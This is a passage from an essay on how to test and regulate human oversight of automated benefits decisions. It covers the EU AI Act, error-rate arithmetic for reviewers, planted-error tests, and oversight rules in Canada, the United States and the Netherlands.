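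A system's features are the easiest part of human oversight to inspect. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements to methods of checking them, proposes confirming that an operator can take control of the system at any time. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) place checks like this at one end of a scale, where an auditor ticks off a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias. At the other end, researchers observe staff overseeing the system and record whether they notice and correct its errors.

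A checklist is easy to use, but an office can pass it without catching a single error. Experiments give better evidence, but they need specialists, and a result from one office may not hold in another, or in the same office after a software update. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. The checklist results will usually be unclear for software that can stop someone's income, because a working override button doesn't show that anyone uses it at the right moment.

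### Deciding what the person is for

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should first decide which role the person is supposed to play. They describe nine roles, which can overlap. For example, a person may correct the system's errors and biases, adapt its output to an unusual situation, or take over when it fails. She may also give reasons for the decision, protect the dignity of the person affected, or be accountable for the outcome.

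Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the whole arrangement of people and software, instead of just adding a person to it. They criticise a habit known as "MABA-MABA", short for "men are better at, machines are better at", in which designers list the strengths of each, divide the work accordingly and assume that the combination will be better than either alone.

Each role needs a different test. If staff are there to take over in an emergency, an inspector could have the software switched off during a drill and time how long they take to start processing claims by hand. If they are there to protect dignity, the inspector would ask whether claimants could speak to someone with power over their case, and the error rate would be irrelevant. A law that names no role lets an agency choose one afterwards to fit what its staff did. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that this kind of hindsight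 lets any form of oversight be defended as the best possible.

Since Article 14 aims to reduce risks, correcting errors is the obvious role to test first.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also treat reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The last column of the table gives examples of what an inspector could check in a benefits office.

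| Condition | Meaning | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make enough difference to the system or its effects | Does the claimant get paid after she rejects a refusal? |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about her situation, including the risk and how to avert it | Can she see the file and explain what the score means? |
| Self-control | She can choose any available course of action and follow it through | How long are her shifts, and how monotonous is the work? |
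| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce risks, with proper regard for other interests | What are her targets, and what happens to staff who often disagree with the software? |

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. They take self-control from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, which is also the basis for the tracking and tracing conditions. Checking the first three conditions can therefore protect the caseworker as well as the claimant. It would be unfair to blame the caseworker for the error if she could not see the file or her rejections had no effect.

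Most of Article 14's list fits this scheme. The powers to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and understanding the system and interpreting its output correspond to epistemic access. Little in the list corresponds to fitting intentions, because the Act regulates what people do, not what they want. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list mentions the system's output but not its input. In Michigan, a supervisor could have understood every fraud finding without knowing that the software had failed to import some wage records.

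An agency influences overseers' intentions through the way it organises their work, which can be inspected. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an overseer who must file a report whenever she overrides an output. If she thinks she could not justify the override adequately, she may let an output stand even though she believes it is wrong. Conflicting roles can have a similar effect, for instance when a caseworker must check the software and also meet a target for closing files.

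The four conditions help explain why oversight fails, but not how often it fails. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how effective oversight must be. An inspector who finds that all four conditions are met still has to find out how many errors remain.

### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that reviewers put right, and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. The error rate after review is:

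*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they introduce. Review reduces the total only if *f* is smaller than *eh*/(1 − *e*).

In an invented example, software recommends whether to grant each of 10,000 benefit applications and is wrong in 5% of them. Reviewers correct 40% of the software's errors and wrongly change 3% of its correct recommendations.

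| | Recommendations | Changed by reviewers | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Correct at first | 9,500 | 285 | 285 |
| Total | 10,000 | 485 | 585 |

Errors rise from 500 to 585, even though 200 of the reviewers' 485 changes were right. There are 19 times as many correct recommendations as wrong ones, so reviewers who wrongly change only 3 in 100 correct recommendations still add more errors than they remove. With these values of *e* and *h*, the break-even value of *f* is about 2.1%.

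The break-even point also depends on how accurate the software is. If the software were wrong in 20% of cases, reviewers who caught 40% of its errors could wrongly change up to 10% of the correct recommendations before they did more harm than good. If it were wrong in only 1% of cases, their limit would be 0.4%. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful when the software is better, and they have fewer errors to practise on.

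For yes-or-no decisions, this means that more than half of the reviewers' changes must be right. In the example, 41% are. An inspector could estimate this share by having experienced officials decide a sample of the changed cases without knowing what the software or the reviewer decided. This would show whether the agency would make fewer errors without the reviewers, though it would not reveal the errors they missed.

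Counting every error equally may be a mistake. Suppose 300 of the software's 500 errors are wrongful refusals and 200 are wrongful grants. The reviewers correct 180 of the refusals and 20 of the grants, and all 285 errors they introduce are wrongful grants. Wrongful refusals then fall from 300 to 120, while wrongful grants rise from 200 to 465. Review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a wrongful grant. Many people would say it does, since a refusal can leave a family without food. But a legislature should settle the weighting before the test, because an agency that chose it afterwards could make almost any result look good.

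### Ability and caution

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. Psychologists use this theory to analyse judgements based on imperfect evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. It separates a person's *sensitivity* (how well they can tell errors from correct outputs) from their *response bias* (how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive). Simple measures of accuracy often confuse the two, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

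In the standard model, sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The reviewers in the example have a *d′* of about 1.6. Suppose their manager tells them to change a recommendation only when they are very sure, and *f* falls from 3% to 1%. If their sensitivity stays the same, *h* falls to about 24%. They now miss 380 errors and introduce 95, or 475 in total. Review has become slightly useful even though the reviewers are no better at recognising errors.

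At this sensitivity, no instruction about how sure to be would bring the total below about 460. To do better, reviewers would need more information or more skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which also treats monitoring as signal detection, holds that the relevant information must be available and that overseers must notice it and interpret it correctly. When a fraud score flags a woman because she keeps moving to escape a violent partner, her reason for moving may be missing from the file, easy to miss on page 14, or in plain view of a caseworker who doesn't see why it matters. The agency would need to collect better information in the first case, redesign the screen in the second and train its staff in the third.

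Bias is harder to fit into the theory because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose software refuses single parents more often than other applicants, but its refusals are equally accurate for both groups. A reviewer who reports this as unfair has found an error if the standard is equal refusal rates, but has raised a false alarm if the standard is equal accuracy. Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that this choice is necessary. An inspector cannot score reviewers' answers if each reviewer chooses their own standard.

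### Planting errors

To measure *h*, an inspector has to know which recommendations were wrong. She could ask experienced officials to decide a random sample of cases afresh, then compare their conclusions with those of the software and the reviewers. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a sample of about 1,840 files would contain 92 errors. At half an hour per file, the review would take 920 hours, or roughly a month's work for six caseworkers. It would measure *e*, *h* and *f* together on real cases. An agency that decides 10,000 claims a month could probably do this once a year.

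A cheaper method is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The number needed for a margin of ten percentage points at 95% confidence is:

1.96² × *h*(1 − *h*) / 0.10²

If reviewers catch about 40% of errors, the inspector would need 92 planted errors to be fairly confident that the true figure was between 30% and 50%. That whole range is below the 57% that reviewers would have to catch to break even in the invented example, so the result would be clear enough to act on. Halving the margin to five points would take about 369 planted errors. These numbers apply to the office as a whole and assume that the results are independent. If all 92 errors went to three caseworkers, the inspector would learn little about the other thirty.

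The test needs correct recommendations as well as planted errors, since a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch all the errors. It also needs more of them than errors. In the example, changing *f* by one percentage point changes the total by 95 errors, while changing *h* by ten points changes it by only 50. A test that reports only the share of errors caught therefore omits *f*, the more important figure. Measuring an *f* of 3% to within one point takes about 1,120 correct recommendations.

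### What the EDPS and the Spanish agency recommend

Two public bodies have recommended testing overseers with planted errors. The EDPS points to Threat Image Projection, used in X-ray screening, which shows staff fictional threats at unpredictable intervals. Staff learn immediately whether they missed one. In its guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), proposes a "forced error" mode. The provider builds it into the system, and the agency using the system switches it on before launch and during training. In one example, the software proposes an amount of aid that does not match a family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark it as an error and enter the right range.

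AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live work could cause a real one. The EDPS's example works in live screening because the threat is fictional. A benefits agency could do something similar with invented claimants if it removed them before sending any money or letters. It should not alter the recommendation for a real claimant, who would be harmed if the reviewer missed the error.

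The two bodies disagree more about how much to review. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions to check. The EDPS accepts that this is often impractical and, despite the limits of sampling, allows agencies to review a selection of cases, with closer scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Selective review can leave fewer errors than reviewing every case. Suppose the agency in the example could identify 1,000 recommendations that contained 300 of the 500 errors. If the same reviewers checked only these before any decision took effect, they would correct 120 errors and introduce 21, leaving 201. Adding the 200 errors in the unreviewed cases gives a total of 401, compared with 585 when they reviewed everything. But the other 9,000 applicants would receive solely automated decisions, for which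 the agency would need legal authority and safeguards. If the law requires a person to consider each applicant's circumstances, the lower error rate is not a sufficient reason to stop doing so.

The EDPS also recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which two people check a decision, either one after the other or independently. The effect depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose two reviewers from the example check every case independently and their mistakes are unrelated. The total rises to about 741 errors if either can change the recommendation, and falls to about 429 if both must agree on a change. In practice, two caseworkers who see the same file and the same score will often make the same mistake, so the benefit would be smaller. An inspector should still ask about the rule for disagreements, because adding a second reviewer can increase errors.

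The EDPS adopts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues but replaces "self-control" with "agency", which it explains as the ability to override the system when appropriate. This shifts attention from the overseer's state of mind to her freedom to act. An exhausted caseworker may be free to override the system but unable to concentrate on the file. However, the EDPS stresses that individual staff should not be solely responsible for meeting the conditions. It wants regular external audits to examine workloads, training, interface design, and whether staff should record their own view before they see the software's.

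AESIA is more precise about records and says the system should log both its recommendation and the responsible person's final decision. This would give an inspector the list of changed cases she needs. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a discussion on a European Commission web forum, contributors argue that this is not enough. Six months later, an organisation may be able to prove that someone overrode a recommendation, but not what was on her screen, which version of the model produced the recommendation, or whether she could still have stopped the decision. Some of these facts are lost unless the system records them at the time.

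Neither document is binding. The EDPS calls for standard measures of oversight but proposes none. AESIA lists 32 items of documentation that providers and deployers can prepare. The list includes a manual describing the forced-error function but no report of how many errors the staff caught, so an agency could produce all 32 items without revealing that its reviewers had missed every planted error.

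### Where the tests stop working

Planting errors to test human oversight works only when the case has a right answer. Where an official has discretion, two careful people can reach different lawful decisions, and counting one of them as an error would penalise the official for using the judgement the law requires. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends giving staff criteria for assessing a good decision when there is no objective answer. An inspector could also limit the planted errors to mistakes that nobody would defend, such as using another claimant's income or refusing a claim on a ground that doesn't exist in law. This would show whether caseworkers read the file, but not whether they used their discretion well.

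People who know they are being tested usually try harder, so a test environment is more likely to overstate *h* than to understate it. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one. Unannounced invented claims reduce this problem but do not remove it if staff learn to recognise them. Results also depend on which errors the testers think to plant, since a wildly wrong amount of aid is easier to spot than a plausible refusal based on a missing record.

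The time allowed for each file can distort the result even more. A caseworker with 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the inspector gives her half an hour per file, the test measures a kind of review the agency doesn't provide. The test should run at the normal pace, which the inspector can check against the system's logs. No single minimum time will suit every task because, as the EDPS points out, checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence.

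The Act's requirement that overseers be enabled to remain aware of automation bias is even harder to measure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines the difficulty of enforcing this requirement and recommends that technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. A caseworker can be aware of the bias and still follow a wrong score, so it would make more sense for an inspector to test how caseworkers respond to wrong scores than to ask whether they know the term.

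### The box-ticking objection

An agency that has to meet a target has a reason to improve the figure instead of the work. Managers can plant easy errors, warn staff about the test or have their best caseworkers take it. A target for overrides would be worse, because staff could meet it by changing correct recommendations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that compliance criteria are hard to turn into practical measures and that standard evaluation methods may not suit oversight arrangements this complex. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that the cost of testing could become an undue burden.

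These are good reasons to design the test carefully, but they don't justify doing without one. Langer, Lazar and Baum also point out that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. Forms can be useful if filling them in makes people think about the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* tried its own documentation template on a hiring system and found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other.

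Several precautions would make a test harder to game. Someone outside the agency should choose the cases, and the agency should publish *h* and *f* together, along with the time spent per file. The EDPS cites a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build "institutionalised distrust" into oversight, which includes disclosing empirical test results and rotating the people who supervise.

A pass mark also needs a baseline. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three increasingly demanding standards: people can take over when the system fails, they can detect its errors, or people and system together do better than either alone. The third suits a public agency that introduces software to improve its decisions. The agency would have to show that officials reviewing the software's output make fewer errors, weighted by harm, than the software alone or officials working without it. The test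 would use cases of realistic difficulty, handled at the agency's normal pace. An inspector could find that an agency had failed this requirement, but could not do so if the rule required only that people oversee the software "effectively".

If oversight fails the test, and better information and training do not bring the errors down to an acceptable level, the agency should stop using the software for these decisions. Removing the reviewers and keeping the software would not necessarily solve the problem. In the invented example, the software alone still makes 500 wrong decisions, which may be too many for a benefit that people need to live on. The EDPS maintains that human oversight cannot make up for a fundamentally flawed system, and that authorities should prohibit systems that violate the law or fundamental rights.

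## Turning meaningful human control into rules for public agencies

Testing caseworkers shows how many errors they catch in the files they see, but not who decided that a fraud score should stop a payment or whether anyone at the agency could still change that decision. Many supporters of meaningful human control think people can exercise it in advance. If so, these earlier choices matter too, and the agency makes them as an organisation.

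The weapons experts in Geneva faced a similar problem, because nobody approves each attack by an autonomous weapon. Their rolling text of December 2025 listed limits that a commander can set before launch. The thought experiment below adapts those limits to benefits offices, though parts of it fail. The experts did not propose this use, and no government has adopted it as a rule.

### Weapons limits in a benefits office

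Suppose an agency wants software to suspend payments when a fraud score passes a threshold. Before the software runs, a senior official would sign a written authorisation, the counterpart of a commander's orders.

The authorisation would limit the types of case, just as orders limit the types of target. It might cover only claimants whose reported earnings conflict with an employer's record for the same fortnight, and exclude households with children. The ICRC's reasons for limiting targets to objects that are military by nature apply here too. Software is safer with facts such as age than with whether two people live as a couple, which can change in a week and takes judgement to answer. But the limit depends on the database being accurate and up to date. If a new baby hasn't been registered yet, the household looks childless and loses its protection.

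A cap on the number of decisions limits how much harm a fault can do before anyone notices it. Suppose the software suspends 10,000 payments a month, 5% of them wrongly, and the first appeals succeed after three months. By then, 1,500 people have wrongly lost their income. If the software has to stop after 1,000 suspensions until officials have re-examined a sample, only 50 people wrongly lose their income before that check. The cap works less well for new claims. A drone that has used up its permitted attacks can return to base, but an agency must still decide every claim it receives, and people wait for money if the software stops approving claims.

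A time limit would make the authorisation lapse after, say, six months unless the official reviewed the results and renewed it. A limit by area would confine a new system to two districts at first. Limits by area are harder to justify in public law than on a battlefield, since claimants in the same circumstances can normally expect the same treatment wherever they live. An agency could defend such a limit for a short trial, but not permanently.

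The rolling text also ruled out significant changes to a weapon's mission parameters without human intervention. Applied to an agency, this rule would stop anyone, including a supplier issuing an update, from changing the threshold, the inputs or their weights without fresh approval. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* similarly requires a new assessment if a department upgrades an existing system's analytical capabilities, applies it to a different group of clients or uses it for another service. Departments do not need a new assessment for security patches, or for retraining that has no significant effect on how the system functions.

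The exemption for retraining is risky, because a small change in the weights can move many people across an unchanged threshold. A score that treats a recent job loss as suspicious will also flag far more people in a recession, even if the software stays the same. The authorisation would therefore have to cover results as well, for example by requiring fresh approval if the number of suspensions doubles in a month.

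Under the rolling text, a weapon could have a mechanism that deactivates it automatically instead of a person able to call it off. An agency could likewise program its software to stop when claimants win more than one in ten appeals. This would be useful because it doesn't depend on a manager admitting that the project has failed. But the agency needs enough staff to do the work without the software, or it will be under pressure to switch it back on. Unlike a missile strike, an agency's past decisions can be reopened, so it should also do that and repay people.

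The military chain of command is the hardest part of meaningful human control to turn into rules for public agencies. An agency can list who chose the score, who set the threshold and who may withdraw the authorisation. But a commander and her subordinates belong to one hierarchy, whereas a suspension may depend on a private supplier, another department's data, a statute and the courts' interpretation of it, and no official has authority over all of these.

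The translation also leaves out what the agency owes each claimant. The law of armed conflict limits harm to civilians but does not require a hearing before an attack. Administrative law normally gives a claimant the chance to respond before she loses her benefit, so an agency could stay within every limit in its authorisation and still act unlawfully by denying her that chance.

### Matching the statute and naming an official

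To apply the tracking condition, an agency could compare its software's criteria with the reasons the statute allows. For each input, its lawyers would write down which legal condition the input helps to establish. If they could not name one, the agency would remove the input.

Testers could then use pairs of invented claimants who differ in one fact. The outcome should change if the law treats that fact as decisive and stay the same if the law treats it as irrelevant. For example, suppose two women each earn A$26,000 in a year and claim benefits for the second half of it. One earns A$1,000 every fortnight, while the other earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first six months and then nothing. The law gives them different amounts, but Robodebt's averaging would have treated them identically, so this pair would have exposed the fault.

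Canada already requires departments to check regularly that a system's outcomes comply with the legislation behind the programme, and to consult their lawyers from the start. Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the lawyers can assess whether the system's rules and data are relevant to the decision and confirm that the programme has the authority to automate it.

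The comparison must account for how the agency uses the output. A statute may let officials investigate on slight suspicion but require evidence before they suspend a payment. Frequent house moves might then justify an investigation but not a suspension. Where officials have discretion, testers can check for forbidden reasons but cannot list every proper one in advance.

A check against the statute is also narrower than the philosophers' condition, which concerns moral reasons. When Dutch courts still accepted that a parent could lose her whole childcare allowance over a small shortfall, software that enforced this rule would have passed the check.

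To meet the tracing requirement, the agency would name an official who can explain the criteria and change them. An inspector could show this official ten past decisions and ask why the software reached each result and what the result would have been if one fact had been different. The official would then change a criterion in a test copy, without needing the supplier's permission, and show that the results changed as she expected.

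In a large department, a senior official often has the authority to change the criteria, while an analyst understands the model. Tracing requires one person who both understands the model and is aware of her own responsibility, so the department would have to train the official or give the analyst more authority. If nobody could meet this requirement because the model is too complex to explain, the agency should not let it determine who loses a benefit.

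### Existing rules in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands

Canada comes closest to such an authorisation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments, although it is an internal government policy, not a statute. It makes the senior official in charge of a programme, normally an Assistant Deputy Minister, responsible for the software the programme uses. The department must publish an impact assessment, which has a field for that official's name.

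The Directive covers any technology, AI or not, that assists or replaces an official's judgement, so a department cannot avoid the rules by having a person make the final decision. It would probably have covered Robodebt's averaging, which replaced enquiries that compliance officers used to make. It does not cover software that only applies clear statutory rules, such as a minimum age. It also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency and national security systems.

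The impact assessment determines how strict the requirements are. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A system that scores more than half of the risk points is at Level III, and one that scores more than three quarters is at Level IV. In the Directive's 2023 text, a human must make the final decision at both levels. The department's most senior civil servant must approve a Level III system before it operates, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, must approve a Level IV system. Software at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the rule on final decisions the same way.

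The scoring can undermine these protections. If a project earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 90 risk points, or 53%, would be at Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. A department could therefore avoid the requirement for a human decision by reporting enough consultation and documentation. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a system looks safer when its risks are unknown.

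Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025 to strengthen the accountability of senior officials and improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at the top two levels. It would also have made departments record complaints and human overrides, and use them to find and correct problems. Older systems had to comply with the amended Directive by 24 June 2026 (Etemad, 2026, in *SCITUS*).

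In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which requires US federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order* quotes the definition, under which the AI's output must be "a principal basis" for a decision or action with legal or similarly significant effects. This test is narrower than Canada's, because an agency could argue that a fraud score is exempt when its caseworkers treat the score as only one of several considerations.

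The American rules are stronger on stopping a system because they make suspension a duty, not just an option. According to the National Law Review, agencies must stop or pause their use of high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum requirements. They can grant waivers, but must publish them with a justification.

The Netherlands relies more on public disclosure. Its national Algorithm Register had 1,424 entries in May 2026. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first, and records the system's status and the type of impact assessment. The register covers more than high-risk AI. For example, the economics ministry (Ministerie van EZ) had registered two high-risk AI systems, ten other "impactful" algorithms and nine algorithms for other reasons.

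Opposition senators in the upper house, the Eerste Kamer, cited the Netherlands Court of Audit's finding that only 5% of high-risk systems were in the register, and doubted that citizens would find it. The interior ministry, Ministerie van BZK, has collected the applicable norms and tools in an "algorithm framework", which includes a human rights impact assessment. Central government bodies agreed in 2022 to assess the human rights impact of new high-risk AI, but the government told the Eerste Kamer that it was still exploring how to make such assessments more binding for certain algorithms. It had expected the AI Act to require them from August 2026, but the EU then postponed that date.

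| | Canada | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Binding government policy | Binding government memo | Public register and framework of norms |
| Before use | Published impact assessment, with expert review from Level II | Testing and impact assessment | Human rights assessment for new high-risk AI in central government |
| Human role | Final decision at Levels III and IV | Training and safeguards for human intervention | Depends on other law |
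| If an agency falls short | Possible measures against departments or individuals | Duty to stop or pause the system, unless waived | Ministry encourages registration |

None of the three sets a general cap on how many decisions a new system may make before someone examines the results. Such a cap would be the simplest weapons measure to borrow, because an agency can count its suspensions exactly.

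### Proof before adoption and distrust afterwards

Green proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public or its representatives then review this justification, and the agency may adopt the system only if they approve.

Under this procedure, a benefits agency that wanted to buy a fraud score would first have to test whether its caseworkers could correct the score's errors, and give up the project if they could not. Promising that caseworkers would check the score would not be enough. Canada's Directive sets many requirements before launch, but its 2023 text does not require evidence that the person making the final decision improves that decision.

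Evidence from before launch can also go out of date, for example when the agency doubles each caseworker's caseload. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, and warns that without such assessment, human oversight could make things worse for the people affected.

During the 2023–24 session, a member of the Dutch lower house suggested something close to Green's second stage in a debate. New high-impact algorithms that process personal data would go before parliament, which could debate them if necessary. With more than a thousand algorithms in the register, members could debate only a few. The rest might appear to have democratic approval without having received much scrutiny, a problem similar to the one Green sees with human reviewers. Parliament would do better to focus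 on systems that can take away someone's income, home or liberty.

Johann Laux's "institutionalised distrust" starts from the assumption that the people who oversee AI will also make mistakes or have bad incentives. Democracies handle this problem in politics by limiting terms of office, dividing powers and letting courts review decisions. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this tradition: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited competences, legal accountability and transparency. A benefits agency that applied them would not let the team that bought the software judge whether it worked, and the people who judged it would serve fixed terms.

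American policy takes the opposite approach to dividing roles. MeriTalk reports that a White House fact sheet describes agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Someone with that job has a reason to want each project to succeed, so another official should decide whether a system has failed.

Laux's principle of collective decisions is also hard to reconcile with tracing, which aims to identify a single responsible person. A committee can correct its members' mistakes, but each member can later say that the others were in favour. An agency could let a panel decide whether the software may run, but hold one named official answerable for how it runs.

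### Cost, diffuse responsibility and the missing hearing

Agencies may object that all this takes too much staff time, and for small agencies that may be true. Suppose one full check of a system takes 200 hours, with half spent on paired cases and interviews and half on re-examining 200 past decisions, at half an hour each. An agency with 10,000 suspensions a month would need 5,000 hours every month to review each one properly, so 200 hours is little by comparison. A small town with 40 suspensions a month could review all of them in 20 hours, so the check would take as much time as ten months of human decisions. The town should probably let its officials decide without the software.

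The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, finds that smaller organisations lag behind in transparency because they have little capacity left to govern the technology they use. It wants the government to invest in the register and the framework. Towns that use the same product could check its criteria together, although each would still need to test its own staff. High oversight costs can also point to a problem with the software itself. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against putting a system into production if people would frequently have to intervene.

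Institutional rules may also spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels it. A Canadian system can pass through the programme's senior official, lawyers, outside experts and the Treasury Board, and each may assume that another has checked for serious faults. Publishing more information does not necessarily help. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in Canada's first federal AI register and found that the register obscures the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems require of staff. They warn that accountability could become a "performative compliance exercise". They studied the register's descriptions, not the departments' daily work, so staff may be better prepared than the entries suggest, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are.

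The remedy is to record a separate decision for each signature. A lawyer would confirm that the criteria match the statute, an expert would confirm that the tests were sound, and the named official would sign off on running the system. Each could then answer for a specific decision. The EDPS insists that adding a human must not deflect accountability for the system, and the same should apply to adding a committee.

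The most serious objection is that a claimant could still lose her benefit without anyone listening to her, even if the agency capped its suspensions, tested its criteria and named a responsible official. These measures may make an error less likely, but they cannot replace a hearing.

However, the agency's rules can require one. The authorisation could let the software propose a suspension but give the claimant a month to speak to an official with the power to stop it. If one in ten of 10,000 claimants asked for this, half-hour hearings would take 500 hours a month, instead of the 5,000 needed to hear everyone. Claimants who did not reply would be no better off than the people in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands whose silence counted against them. For these claimants, the authorisation would have to forbid suspension until an official had tried to reach them another way and found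 evidence for it beyond the unanswered letter.
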